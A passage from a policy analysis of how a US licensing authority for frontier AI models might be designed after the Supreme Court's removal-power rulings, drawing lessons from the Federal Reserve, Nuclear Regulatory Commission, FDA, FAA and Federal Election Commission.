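Thomas replied that the early banks were a poor comparison because they had no government power over anyone. They provided banking services to the government and did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The people who designed the Fed ridiculed the American tradition and admired Germany's central bank. Today the Board writes rules for banks and can fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements and ban individuals from working in banking. Under *Slaughter* these are executive powers, so Thomas thought the President must be able to remove the people who use them.

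Barrett saw the same tension but did not say the protection was invalid. She asked whether all the Board's powers over banks relate to monetary policy, and whether those that do not are safe just because they already exist. She also objected that the majority had settled the question in a few paragraphs when neither side had briefed it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, likewise thought the Court had decided too much too soon. He thought both of the district judge's grounds were wrong and would have granted the stay for that reason, without considering any other grounds.

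Kavanaugh defended the decision to settle the Fed's status. He argued that after *Slaughter*, any doubt about it could unsettle the economy, because people would wonder whether the President could fire several governors at once. This is a good reason to answer the question quickly, but it does not show that the majority's answer was right.

Thomas and Barrett have the stronger argument about bank regulation. Roberts cites the early banks' role as a "watchdog" over state banks, but a large bank can discipline smaller ones through ordinary business dealings, without any power to fine them. His account is also weak because the President could remove the five of the Second Bank's 25 directors whom he appointed. The other twenty were independent because private stockholders had chosen them. The history therefore supports private control of a central bank better than it supports limits on a President's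 power to fire presidential appointees, such as the Fed's governors. Even so, five justices upheld the governors' protection and only Thomas would have struck it down, so it looks secure for now.

### Whether an AI regulator could claim the exception

The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to judge other agencies by looking for similar institutions from the founding era. For an AI approval authority, a useful precedent would be an early body that controlled what private businesses could make or sell and whose members the President could not dismiss. If the First Congress had created a board to license gunpowder mills and close unsafe ones, and had protected its members from removal, lawyers for an AI authority could argue that the founders wanted to keep decisions about dangerous technology away from the President.

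No justice mentioned such a body in either case. The Sinking Fund Commission, which Sotomayor cited, does not fit, because it managed the national debt and the President could dismiss most of its members.

It is unclear how closely an agency would have to match a historical precedent to qualify for an exception. Roberts accepted a loose match for the Fed, though he could at least compare one national bank with another. Barrett's question about whether history might allow other exceptions went unanswered. An AI authority could link itself to the eighteenth century only by describing its job in very general terms, such as protecting the public from harm. The FTC lost even though it could probably have found precedents at that level of generality too.

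Supporters of an independent AI authority might instead argue that frontier models matter as much as money does. Roberts and Kavanaugh both stressed the economic importance of an independent Fed. However, Kavanaugh wrote that the Fed's historical tradition mattered most "for constitutional purposes", and *Collins* had already rejected the idea that the President's removal power depends on an agency's importance. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, refusing to let a developer release a model would be an exercise of executive power, however high the stakes.

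The technical difficulty of regulating AI also does little to support a similar exception for AI regulators. Congress wanted expert commissioners at the FTC too, and Thomas, borrowing a phrase from *Slaughter*, wrote that the framers had rejected a "promised land of technocratic governance".

Hamilton's worry about suspicion also applies to AI as a matter of policy. If the public thinks the White House decides which models pass, an approval will do little to reassure it, even if the tests were honest. But under *Slaughter*, a good reason for independence is not enough without the history to support it.

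An AI regulator that copied the Fed's structure would still lack the history behind the Fed's exception. Roberts counted separate funding against the CFPB in *Seila Law*, but in *Cook* he cited the Fed's separate budget as part of its deliberate distance from politics. The Court would probably treat an AI authority with fourteen-year terms and its own income as it treated the CFPB.

Congress might also consider giving AI approvals to the Fed itself. Roberts seems to have anticipated this, writing in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". *SCOTUS*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, treats this as a prohibition, though Roberts left the question open. Approving frontier models has almost nothing to do with monetary policy, so a developer would have a strong case against the arrangement, and the lawsuit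 could reopen the question of the governors' own protection from removal.

The Fed can probably use its existing powers to regulate how banks use AI models. That would reach some of the developers' customers, but it would not let the Fed decide which models developers may release. These rules would also be open to White House influence, because Executive Order 14215 applies to them.

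## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a licensing commission under presidential control

Of the existing US commissions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the most like an AI approval authority. A company needs its license to build or run a civilian nuclear reactor. The NRC therefore judges a dangerous technology before anyone uses it, whereas the FTC mostly deals with companies after they have done something wrong. Under *Slaughter*, the President can now fire the NRC's members at will. By the time of that ruling, the White House had already spent a year pressing the commission to approve reactors faster.

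### Why Congress separated safety from promotion

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, so an official who refused a licence was holding back an industry the agency was trying to build. Congress dissolved that commission in 1974. The new NRC took over safety standards and licences, and promotion eventually went to the Department of Energy. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the legal scholars Rowell and Mathews in The Regulatory Review, explains that Congress was content to leave promotion to the President but wanted licensing somewhere else because it had gone badly when mixed with politics and industry pressure.

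After the split, four of the first five NRC commissioners had experience at the old commission, according to *The transformation of the NRC*, a history of all 42 commissioners (Geiger, 2026). An AI approval authority would probably also have trouble bringing in outsiders, since most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the developers or for a government body that works closely with them.

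The President nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, with one ending every 30 June, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) explains. No party may hold more than three seats, and the statute lets the President remove a commissioner only for the same causes that apply to FTC commissioners. Three members make a quorum. Commissioners cannot stay on after their terms end, so seats sit empty when the Senate is slow to confirm successors.

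The removal clause never covered the job of chair, and Presidents used that gap to change who held it. Jimmy Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as chair in December 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Ronald Reagan put Hendrie back in March 1981, and Geiger reports that people saw this as a reaction to slow licensing under Hendrie's replacement.

### How the NRC decides on a licence

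In March 2024 TerraPower, a company chaired by Bill Gates, applied through a subsidiary to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Nobody formally contested the application.

| Step | Who took it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Formal review begins | Staff | May 2024 |
| Final environmental statement | Staff | October 2025 |
| Opinion on safety | Outside expert committee | November 2025 |
| Safety evaluation | Staff | December 2025 |
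| Written questions to staff and applicant | Commissioners | January 2026 |
| Decision to authorise the permit | Commissioners | March 2026 |

The staff did most of the technical work. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress created to give the commissioners independent advice, supported the permit.

The commissioners had a narrower job. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* on Kemmerer, they explain that they decide whether the staff's review was sufficient and whether logic and fact reasonably support its findings, rather than reviewing the application from scratch. They must reach their own conclusions on some environmental questions, but they do not second-guess technical findings unless the review was inadequate or poorly explained. They asked the staff and the company nine questions, including one about fighting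 sodium fires. The permit allows TerraPower's subsidiary to build the reactor, but the subsidiary needs a separate licence to operate it.

If someone who would be affected by a reactor challenges an application, the case normally goes to a licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts. The commissioners can review the board's decision. Under a rule the NRC finalised on 30 October 2026, most contested cases should take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America, which republishes the agency's announcements.

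The law also requires a hearing on a construction permit when nobody contests it. At Kemmerer, the hearing was a written exchange with the commissioners at the end of the review. In June 2026 the NRC moved these hearings to about 30 days after it accepts an application, and delegated them to the executive director for operations, who heads the staff (Marlin 2026, *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline*). The public can now speak before the staff have reached their conclusions. But a hearing that early cannot examine the safety evaluation, which has not been written yet, and the commissioners lose a formal occasion to question the finished work in public. If an AI approval authority delegated approvals in this way, it would need something like the FTC's rule that lets a minority of commissioners call a delegated decision back to the full commission.

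### Executive Order 14300

In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders meant to expand nuclear power. They let the energy secretary approve some advanced reactor designs and projects, which offered developers a way around the NRC. Executive Order 14300 (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025) dealt with the commission itself.

The order told the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on whether to keep an existing one running. If the NRC misses a deadline, it loses some of the hourly fees it charges applicants, but the reactor does not get automatic approval. The NRC also had to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due by 23 February 2026 and final rules by 23 November. It had to cut staff and shrink the expert committee to the minimum the law requires.

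Trump also directed the NRC to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This brings back some of the mix of promotion and safety regulation that Congress tried to end in 1974. Congress had already moved in the same direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

The rewrite covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They were most worried about a proposal to replace the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds.

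The White House became a source of delay because Executive Order 14215 also sends the NRC's rules to the White House's regulatory review office. On 1 September, one proposed rule on reactor licensing and oversight had been under review for 46 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). It still had to go through public comment and a second White House review, so it had little chance of becoming final by the November deadline. A minor rule on credit ratings had been waiting for 358 days. The first major change to reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300 became final only on 22 October.

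### The firing of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029. No President had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. Trump had nominated Hanson in 2020, and Biden had made him chair. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that the dismissal e-mail gave no reason. A White House spokesperson said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

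Before the firing, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Republicans held the two seats with terms ending in June 2025 and June 2026. If everyone had served a full term, Trump could not have added a third Republican until Bradley Crowell's term ends in June 2027. The firing helped him get a Republican majority in December 2025, about eighteen months sooner.

Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned at the end of July, which left the commission with two Democrats and one Republican until December. Three members were the minimum for a quorum, so if Trump had fired another Democrat, the commission could not have voted on anything until the Senate confirmed someone. This gave the remaining Democrats some protection, because Trump wanted the commission to issue the permits that reactors need to go ahead. A quorum requirement would not protect commissioners from a President who wanted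 their agency to stop work.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, also objected to the dismissal, warning that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors (American Nuclear Society, 2025). A developer who expects to need a second licence in five years has reason to care whether the next President can replace the commissioners who will decide on it.

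Ho Nieh took Hanson's seat on 4 December 2025, and Douglas Weaver took Caputo's on 22 December. On 8 January 2026, Trump made Nieh chair in place of David Wright, a fellow Republican. *Trump replaces NRC chair as he remakes agency* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Wright had told lawmakers he pushed back when an Energy Department lawyer suggested the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactors that the department or the Pentagon had already vetted. Nobody has shown that Trump replaced him for this reason. Nieh promised senators that the NRC would decide independently, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who had criticised Hanson's firing, supported advancing his nomination.

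Nieh and Weaver both worked at the NRC for about 20 years and later ran regulatory affairs for nuclear companies. Three of the five current commissioners have worked in the industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. This experience is useful, but it also makes industry capture more plausible.

### Faster permits and fewer staff

The NRC approved three advanced reactor projects for construction in 2026. It reviewed Kemmerer in 18 months instead of the planned 27. In September it approved the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project after 14 months, four months early. On 9 November it approved Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a chemical site in Texas, on an 18-month schedule (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)).

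It is hard to say how much of this speed came from presidential pressure. The staff had been reviewing Kemmerer for a year before Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The chief executive of X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, partly credited reforms that Congress had passed over six years.

Geiger cites Crowell's testimony that the NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff in 2025, including the general counsel, the executive director for operations and many senior technical experts.

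Two rules from the autumn of 2026 reduce independent checking. The first lets applicants rely on test data from Energy Department and military demonstration reactors. Applicants must still prove they meet the NRC's requirements, and the agency says it will evaluate each project's safety independently. However, the rule gives the department that promotes nuclear power a bigger part in producing the evidence for a licence. The second rule, which the NRC announced on 12 November, limits the expert committee to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chair supported the change. The limit should save time on familiar designs if the staff can tell which questions are novel.

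### Whether accidents are now more likely

Rowell and Mathews argued in July 2026 that they are, unless others make up for the loss of independence. They think the NRC was already overwhelmed, because it had to judge unfamiliar reactor designs under a new mission from Congress and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* had reduced its authority to interpret its own statutes. Now a President who wants faster licensing can fire any commissioner who resists, so the easiest course for commissioners is to approve every application. The industry may not catch the resulting mistakes, because many companies relied on a cautious regulator for decades and lost the skills to analyse risk themselves.

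They see several remaining safeguards. The NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for the public, whatever the President wants, and a court can overturn a licence that breaks this rule. After *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a President cannot stretch its wording as far as before. But judges know little about reactors, examine some technical judgements less closely, and usually get involved only after the NRC has acted.

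Insurers may help too. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and join an industry pool, and Rowell and Mathews expect premiums to rise for companies that cannot show they have analysed their risks. But the Act also caps the industry's liability for an accident, which weakens this safeguard because insurers have no reason to charge for damage they will never have to cover.

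Congress can clarify the statutes and question commissioners in public. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for every formal objection its staff had filed against the new rules, along with the commissioners' votes. In September 2026, a House committee unanimously advanced six nuclear bills on subjects including hearings, technical review, staffing and transparency (Finan, *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November and, from January, will chair the committees that oversee the agency.

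I find the argument that the risk will rise convincing, but Rowell and Mathews do not estimate by how much, and a small increase in a very low probability might be worth accepting for more clean power. We will not learn the answer from accident records soon, because TerraPower's subsidiary expects to finish building Kemmerer in 2031 and Long Mott would start up in the early 2030s at best. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under Obama, cites the serious but single example of Japan, which she says had no independent regulator before the Fukushima accident.

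### The case that the NRC was too slow

Trump's order contains the main argument for the other side. Of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, 133 were completed. Only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harms of that caution, including pollution from other sources of power. There is good reason to expect this of an independent safety agency, because the public will blame its members for an accident but hardly ever for a reactor that nobody built. A President has to answer for electricity prices as well as safety, and so may strike a better balance.

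Nieh made a related point about power demand at an energy summit in June 2026 and also said that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In November he said that from now on the NRC should improve without waiting for the President or Congress to force it, which comes close to admitting that both had needed to.

The comparison of reactor numbers is weaker than it looks. The NRC opened in 1975, so it authorised some of the 133 itself. Utilities also cancelled many reactors in the 1970s and 1980s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected. *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over* (Simon August, 2026) quotes Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, as saying that licensing "is not the bottleneck at the moment" and that parts, fuel and project management matter more. Dow,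 the chemical company behind Long Mott, has its permit but has not decided whether to build.

Even if the NRC was too slow, that does not show the President needed the power to fire its members. Congress, which is also elected, had ordered faster licensing in 2019 and 2024 without changing the removal clause. In March 2026, 21 months before the legal deadline, the NRC finished the framework for advanced reactors that Congress had asked for in 2019. Presidential control also does not always favour building. Many people saw Obama's choice of chair in 2009 as part of his effort to end the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. A President who distrusted AI could use the same control over an AI regulator to hold up every frontier model.

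### What an AI approval authority could borrow

The NRC's division of labour between staff and commissioners would suit AI well. If the staff have to publish a safety evaluation before the commissioners vote, a President can still replace the commissioners, but replacements who approve a model the staff thought dangerous will have to explain why. A court can then compare their reasons with the evidence. An outside expert committee adds a second opinion. The NRC's experience suggests that Congress should list in the statute what such a committee must review, because Trump could order the NRC committee's reviews cut only to the legal minimum.

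Congress can also still assign promotion and safety to separate agencies, because doing so does not restrict the President's power to remove officials. An AI approval authority could sit outside the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the industry's growth. The separation would be less effective than it was in 1974, because the same President can now dismiss the heads of both agencies, but it would still keep one official from having to pursue both goals.

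Timing is the biggest difference. An eighteen-month review is fast for a reactor that may run for 40 years or more, but a frontier model would be out of date by the end of it, and its developer would have changed it many times. An AI approval authority would have to decide in weeks. It could do some of the work in advance by approving a developer's testing methods and security, much as the NRC plans to use standard applications for mass-produced small reactors.

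Reactor safety also rests on decades of engineering. The Kemmerer applicant worked through accident scenarios of varying probability and calculated how each part of the plant would respond. AI testers can measure some dangerous abilities, but they have no comparable way to estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster. This gives a President more room to dispute their conclusions. Mistakes with AI are also harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas the NRC can order a reactor to shut down.

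The NRC's penalty for missing a deadline might also work for an AI regulator. If the regulator lost fees when it missed a deadline but the model stayed off the market until approved, staff would have a reason to hurry and the public would remain protected. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would remove that protection.

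## The Food and Drug Administration: product approval under one removable head

Proposals to license AI models often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, vaccines and tobacco products in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a technology industry research group, argues that the FDA is effective because it controls entry to the market. A large company can treat a fine as a routine expense, but it earns nothing from a drug it isn't allowed to sell.

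The FDA has one head, the commissioner, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The commissioner has no fixed term and reports to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The President can fire either official at any time. The FDA had no removal protection even before *Slaughter*, so its history is good evidence of what other limits on political control can achieve.

### The other limits

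Career civil servants do the scientific review. The commissioner delegates most approvals to the directors of the FDA's centres for drugs, vaccines and other products, who delegate many further down. A commissioner who wants a different result has to overrule or replace the official who would normally sign. But this delegation is only a custom, and superiors can reverse it. In September 2020, for example, the health secretary, Alex Azar, took back the power to sign the FDA's rules.

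The FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts on difficult applications. The committee usually votes in public, but its vote does not bind the agency, and the FDA can usually choose not to hold a vote.

The statutes also set a standard of evidence. Since 1962, a drug's maker has had to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. A new tobacco product faces a looser test. The product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", considering both people who use tobacco and people who don't. An AI statute would probably be closer to the tobacco test, because it would have to weigh a model's benefits to its users against risks to everyone else.

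Finally, a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency departed from its own policy without explaining why.

### Emergency contraception

Plan B is a pill that prevents pregnancy if a woman takes it soon after sex. In 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23–4 to let pharmacies sell it without a prescription, but the FDA refused the next year. GAO later found that the officials who would normally have signed the refusal disagreed with it and did not sign. The acting head of the drug centre signed instead.

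Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, ruled in 2009 that the FDA had given in to pressure from George W. Bush's White House over the emergency contraceptive Plan B. He ordered the agency to allow nonprescription sales to 17-year-olds but sent the question of younger girls back to it, partly because he thought he could trust the new leaders a new President had nominated.

In 2011 the manufacturer of Plan B One-Step, a one-pill emergency contraceptive, applied to sell it without a prescription to all ages. The reviewers, including gynaecologists and paediatricians, recommended approval. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg, M.D. on Plan B One-Step* (2011), Hamburg wrote that she agreed with them but that the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had ordered her to refuse. Sebelius objected that the manufacturer's studies had no data on the youngest girls who could become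 pregnant, some of whom are 11. President Obama endorsed her decision the next day.

Hamburg obeyed, but her statement recorded the disagreement on the day it happened and became evidence in court. In April 2013, Korman found in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that Sebelius had overridden FDA policies without explanation. The FDA let shops sell other drugs that were unsafe for children with no restriction beyond a warning on the label, and he considered the concern about 11-year-olds an "excuse" for restricting everyone else. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that he also thought it "hardly clear" that Sebelius had the power to give the order. According to Fisher's *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach* (2022), the FDA lifted the restrictions that June and did not pursue an appeal.

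The limits worked, but only after eighteen months, which would be far too slow for a frontier model. The lawsuit also depended on a procedural accident. Sebelius's order concerned the manufacturer's application, and the manufacturer did not sue. The plaintiffs were women's health advocates who had separately petitioned the FDA for the same change, and the agency rejected their petition five days after the order. An AI statute could give outsiders a similar right to petition the authority about a model and challenge its answer in court. Without that right, outsiders may have no way to contest a decision the developer is content with.

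Sebelius could intervene because the FDA is part of a department. Seven former commissioners proposed in 2019 that Congress make it an independent agency. That change would remove the secretary from the chain of command, but after *Slaughter* it could not stop a President from giving the commissioner the same order.

### The pandemic decisions of 2020

In March 2020 President Trump began promoting hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. On 28 March the FDA authorised its emergency use for some hospital patients. Emergency authorisation requires much less evidence than ordinary approval. The FDA needs only a reasonable belief that a product may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Rick Bright, whose agency in the health department had requested the authorisation, later said that political appointees had pushed for much wider access and that he had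 supported the narrower version as a compromise.

The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, a little over eleven weeks after granting it, once trials suggested that the drug did not help and concerns grew about its effects on the heart. The emergency standard had been too weak to prevent the mistake. If an AI statute had an emergency route with a lower standard, a President under pressure would have a strong reason to use it.

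The FDA had more success with its vaccine guidance. In September 2020 its staff wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. That requirement made a vaccine before the November election very unlikely. Trump said the proposal sounded political, and the White House held it up. On 6 October the FDA published the same criteria in a briefing document for its vaccine advisory committee, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day.

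The committee gave the staff a way to publish without White House clearance. Nine manufacturers had also helped by publicly promising in September not to seek approval early, because a vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell. AI developers might have less reason to back a strict regulator, since most of their customers can judge a model's usefulness by trying it but cannot see whether it would help someone make a weapon.

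Pfizer applied on 20 November, and the committee voted 17–4 for its vaccine on 10 December. The next day, according to the Washington Post, Trump's chief of staff told the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it by nightfall or resign. Hahn disputed that account. The FDA authorised the vaccine that evening. The reviewers and the committee already supported it, so any threat probably sped up the decision by only a few hours.

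### Departures and overruled staff in 2025 and 2026

Delegation to career officials protects decisions only while those officials are hard to replace. Peter Marks, who had run the vaccine centre since 2016, resigned in March 2025, reportedly after the health department told him to leave or be fired. Days later, mass firings left hundreds of FDA positions vacant, according to Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). But the tobacco centre later withdrew nearly all of the layoff notices it had sent to 229 employees, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Filing Shows FDA Rescinded 229 CTP RIF Notices*. Scott Gottlieb, who was commissioner in Trump's first term, said that political appointees had taken over as heads of the drug and vaccine centres, jobs that career officials typically hold.

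Several product decisions then departed from normal practice. In April 2025 Sara Brenner, the FDA's second-ranking official, told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). The agency approved the vaccine a month later with restrictions it had not previously imposed. Brenner also helped oversee a voucher programme that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured. The commissioner, Marty Makary, removed long-standing warnings from some hormone treatments without convening an advisory committee. He called the committee process "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive".

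Officials did not have to break a rule to skip the committee or delay a vaccine by a month. Both actions are hard to challenge in court, because consulting the committee is mostly at the agency's discretion and a short delay may end before a judge can hear the case.

### The flavoured vapes

The dispute that preceded Makary's departure was about mango and blueberry e-cigarettes from Glas, a small Los Angeles company that had applied for authorisation in 2021. In February 2026 FDA reviewers were ready to authorise the products because buyers must unlock each device with an app that checks their age, but one of Makary's deputies blocked the decision. Trump, who had promised in his campaign to "save" vaping, reportedly pressed Makary to change course, and the FDA authorised the products in early May.

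Makary resigned on 12 May, after Trump had signed off on a plan to fire him, according to CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions*. Jewett's (2026) *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* reports that Makary had told people close to him that he could not approve flavoured vapes in good conscience. The White House told Fortune (2026) that only science guided its health policy and that the Biden administration had restricted flavoured vapes despite evidence that they help adults quit smoking.

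On the Glas products, the President wanted what the reviewers had recommended, and Commissioner Makary blocked it. Removal protection would have let him keep doing so. It protects the judgement of whoever holds the office, which may be better or worse than the staff's.

The FDA's published reasons were thin, however. *Why is the FDA approving kid-friendly, fruit-flavored e-cigarettes?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a six-page memo that appeared more than a month after the decision. The memo for Juul's menthol products was more than 90 pages long. Smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely, but the fruit flavours did not do significantly better than the tobacco flavour. The FDA had expected earlier flavoured products to show that extra benefit. It waived the requirement for Glas because of the age check, although its own draft guidance in March had noted a lack of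 real-world experience with such technology. An AI statute could prevent late explanations by making an approval take effect only when the authority publishes its reasons.

A second decision that week is harder to defend. On 8 May the FDA announced that it would let companies sell certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while their applications were still under scientific review. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of this only the night before. The agency also skipped the usual public comment period. Perrone reports that the large tobacco companies Reynolds American and Altria had given millions to political groups supporting Trump. A former FDA tobacco director expected big companies to benefit most, because few others get as far as scientific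 review.

Congress required companies to get an order from the FDA before selling a new tobacco product, but the announcement lets some companies sell without one. There is a reasonable case for a more relaxed policy, because teenage vaping is at its lowest in more than ten years, most researchers think e-cigarettes are much less harmful than cigarettes, and shops are already full of illegal flavoured products. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (2026) asks a court to enforce the requirement Congress set. A vape maker wants to join the case to defend the policy, telling the court that a reversal could take its products off the shelves (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*).

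The head of an AI approval authority may find that the easiest way around the law is to promise not to enforce it. The head would not have to approve a dangerous model, defend the evidence or overrule a reviewer. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce. A published general policy is easier to challenge than a single refusal, so a careful head would avoid publishing one. Congress could respond by letting competitors or state attorneys general sue a developer that releases a model without approval.

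Courts can also check an agency that is too strict. A federal appeals court found that the FDA's repeated refusals to approve flavoured vapes amounted to a rule that the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

### The Federal Aviation Administration and its five-year term

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. It also has one head, but since 1994 the law has given each new administrator a five-year term. The statute does not restrict the President's reasons for removing an administrator. Six people had held the job under the five-year rule by January 2025.

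| Administrator | In office | Why they left | When the presidency changed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Garvey | 1997–2002 | Term ended | Stayed about 18 months |
| Marion Blakey | 2002–2007 | Term ended | No change during term |
| Randy Babbitt | 2009–2011 | Resigned after an arrest | No change during term |
| Michael Huerta | 2013–2018 | Term ended | Stayed about a year |
| Steve Dickson | 2019–2022 | Resigned | Stayed about 14 months |
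| Michael Whitaker | 2023–2025 | Resigned | Left the same day |

Three of the six administrators served the full five years. Three of the four who faced a new President from the other party stayed for a year or more, though nothing in the statute stopped the President from firing them. The term seems to have created an expectation that the administrator would stay. It helped that aviation safety divides the parties much less than consumer lending does. This difference may be why the fixed term at the CFPB did so little to keep its director in office once the director lost removal protection.

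The Senate confirmed Michael Whitaker as head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) 98–0 in October 2023, but after Trump's election he announced that he would leave on inauguration day in January 2025, with more than three and a half years of his term remaining. Elon Musk, a major Trump donor, had called for his resignation after the FAA proposed fining Musk's company SpaceX about $633,000. Whitaker did not give that as his reason. Nine days after he left, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA had no confirmed head at the time, though nobody has shown that this contributed to the accident. The Senate confirmed his successor, Bryan Bedford, in July.

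A fixed term also does little to limit industry influence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Congress tightened the rules on such delegation in 2020. AI developers will probably run many of their own safety tests too, whoever leads the authority.

### The case for one head

The main practical argument for a single head is speed. The FDA authorised Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine 21 days after the company applied, without waiting for several commissioners to agree. A single head can also correct a mistake quickly. In early 2026 the FDA refused to consider Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine, then reversed itself within days, but the refusal had already made drug companies question whether the agency was still predictable. For routine approvals, the advantage over a commission is small, because commissioners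 can also delegate these to staff. A single head is much faster when a regulator has to change its test methods or settle a dispute between reviewers, and both would happen often in AI.

The vape decision shows how Kagan's appealing principle in *Seila Law*, that people know whom to blame when an agency has one head, can fail in practice. Ten Democrats could not tell who had made the decision, so in a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) they asked the FDA to list the political appointees involved. When an order comes from above the agency head, the head is formally responsible for a choice someone else made.

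The departure of a single head can also delay questioning by Congress, which should otherwise be easy with one person in charge. Makary was due to testify the day after he resigned, and the Senate subcommittee postponed the hearing. Six months later, he publicly accused the White House of caving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). On a commission, he could have published the same objection as a dissent on the day of the vote.

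The FDA's separate income from company fees did not protect Makary either. The fees cover much of the cost of reviewing the companies' drugs. AI Now warns that this gives industry leverage, because the FDA renegotiates the fees with companies every five years and reports to them on how it spends the money. An AI authority that relied on fees to protect itself from the White House or Congress would need Congress to set them without such a negotiation.

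Since May, the FDA has had only acting heads. Trump withdrew his nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after Republican support in the Senate wavered, according to Associated Press' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Two weeks later the administration chose Sara Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, as the next acting commissioner, an appointment that did not require a Senate vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and some analysts now expect the agency to have no confirmed commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

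## The Federal Election Commission: quorums and votes that need both parties

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on raising and spending money in federal elections. Congress wanted to stop either party from using those rules against the other, so it gave neither enough votes to act alone. The statute does not mention removal, so the FEC's record is useful evidence of what voting rules can do when the President can fire the commissioners.

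### Six members and four votes

The President nominates six commissioners for staggered six-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. No party may hold more than three seats. The members choose their own chair, who serves for one year. Making policy or taking enforcement action requires at least four agreeing votes (Garrett 2023, *Federal Election Commission*). When each party has three members, neither can reach four without at least one vote from the other.

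When the commissioners split 3–3 over whether to investigate a complaint, they usually end up closing the case, which favours the accused. If they split over a campaign's request for an advisory opinion, the campaign gets neither the opinion nor the legal protection it provides.

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published figures on these splits when she left in 2017. Deadlocks made up 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases that closed in 2006 and 30% in cases that closed in 2016.

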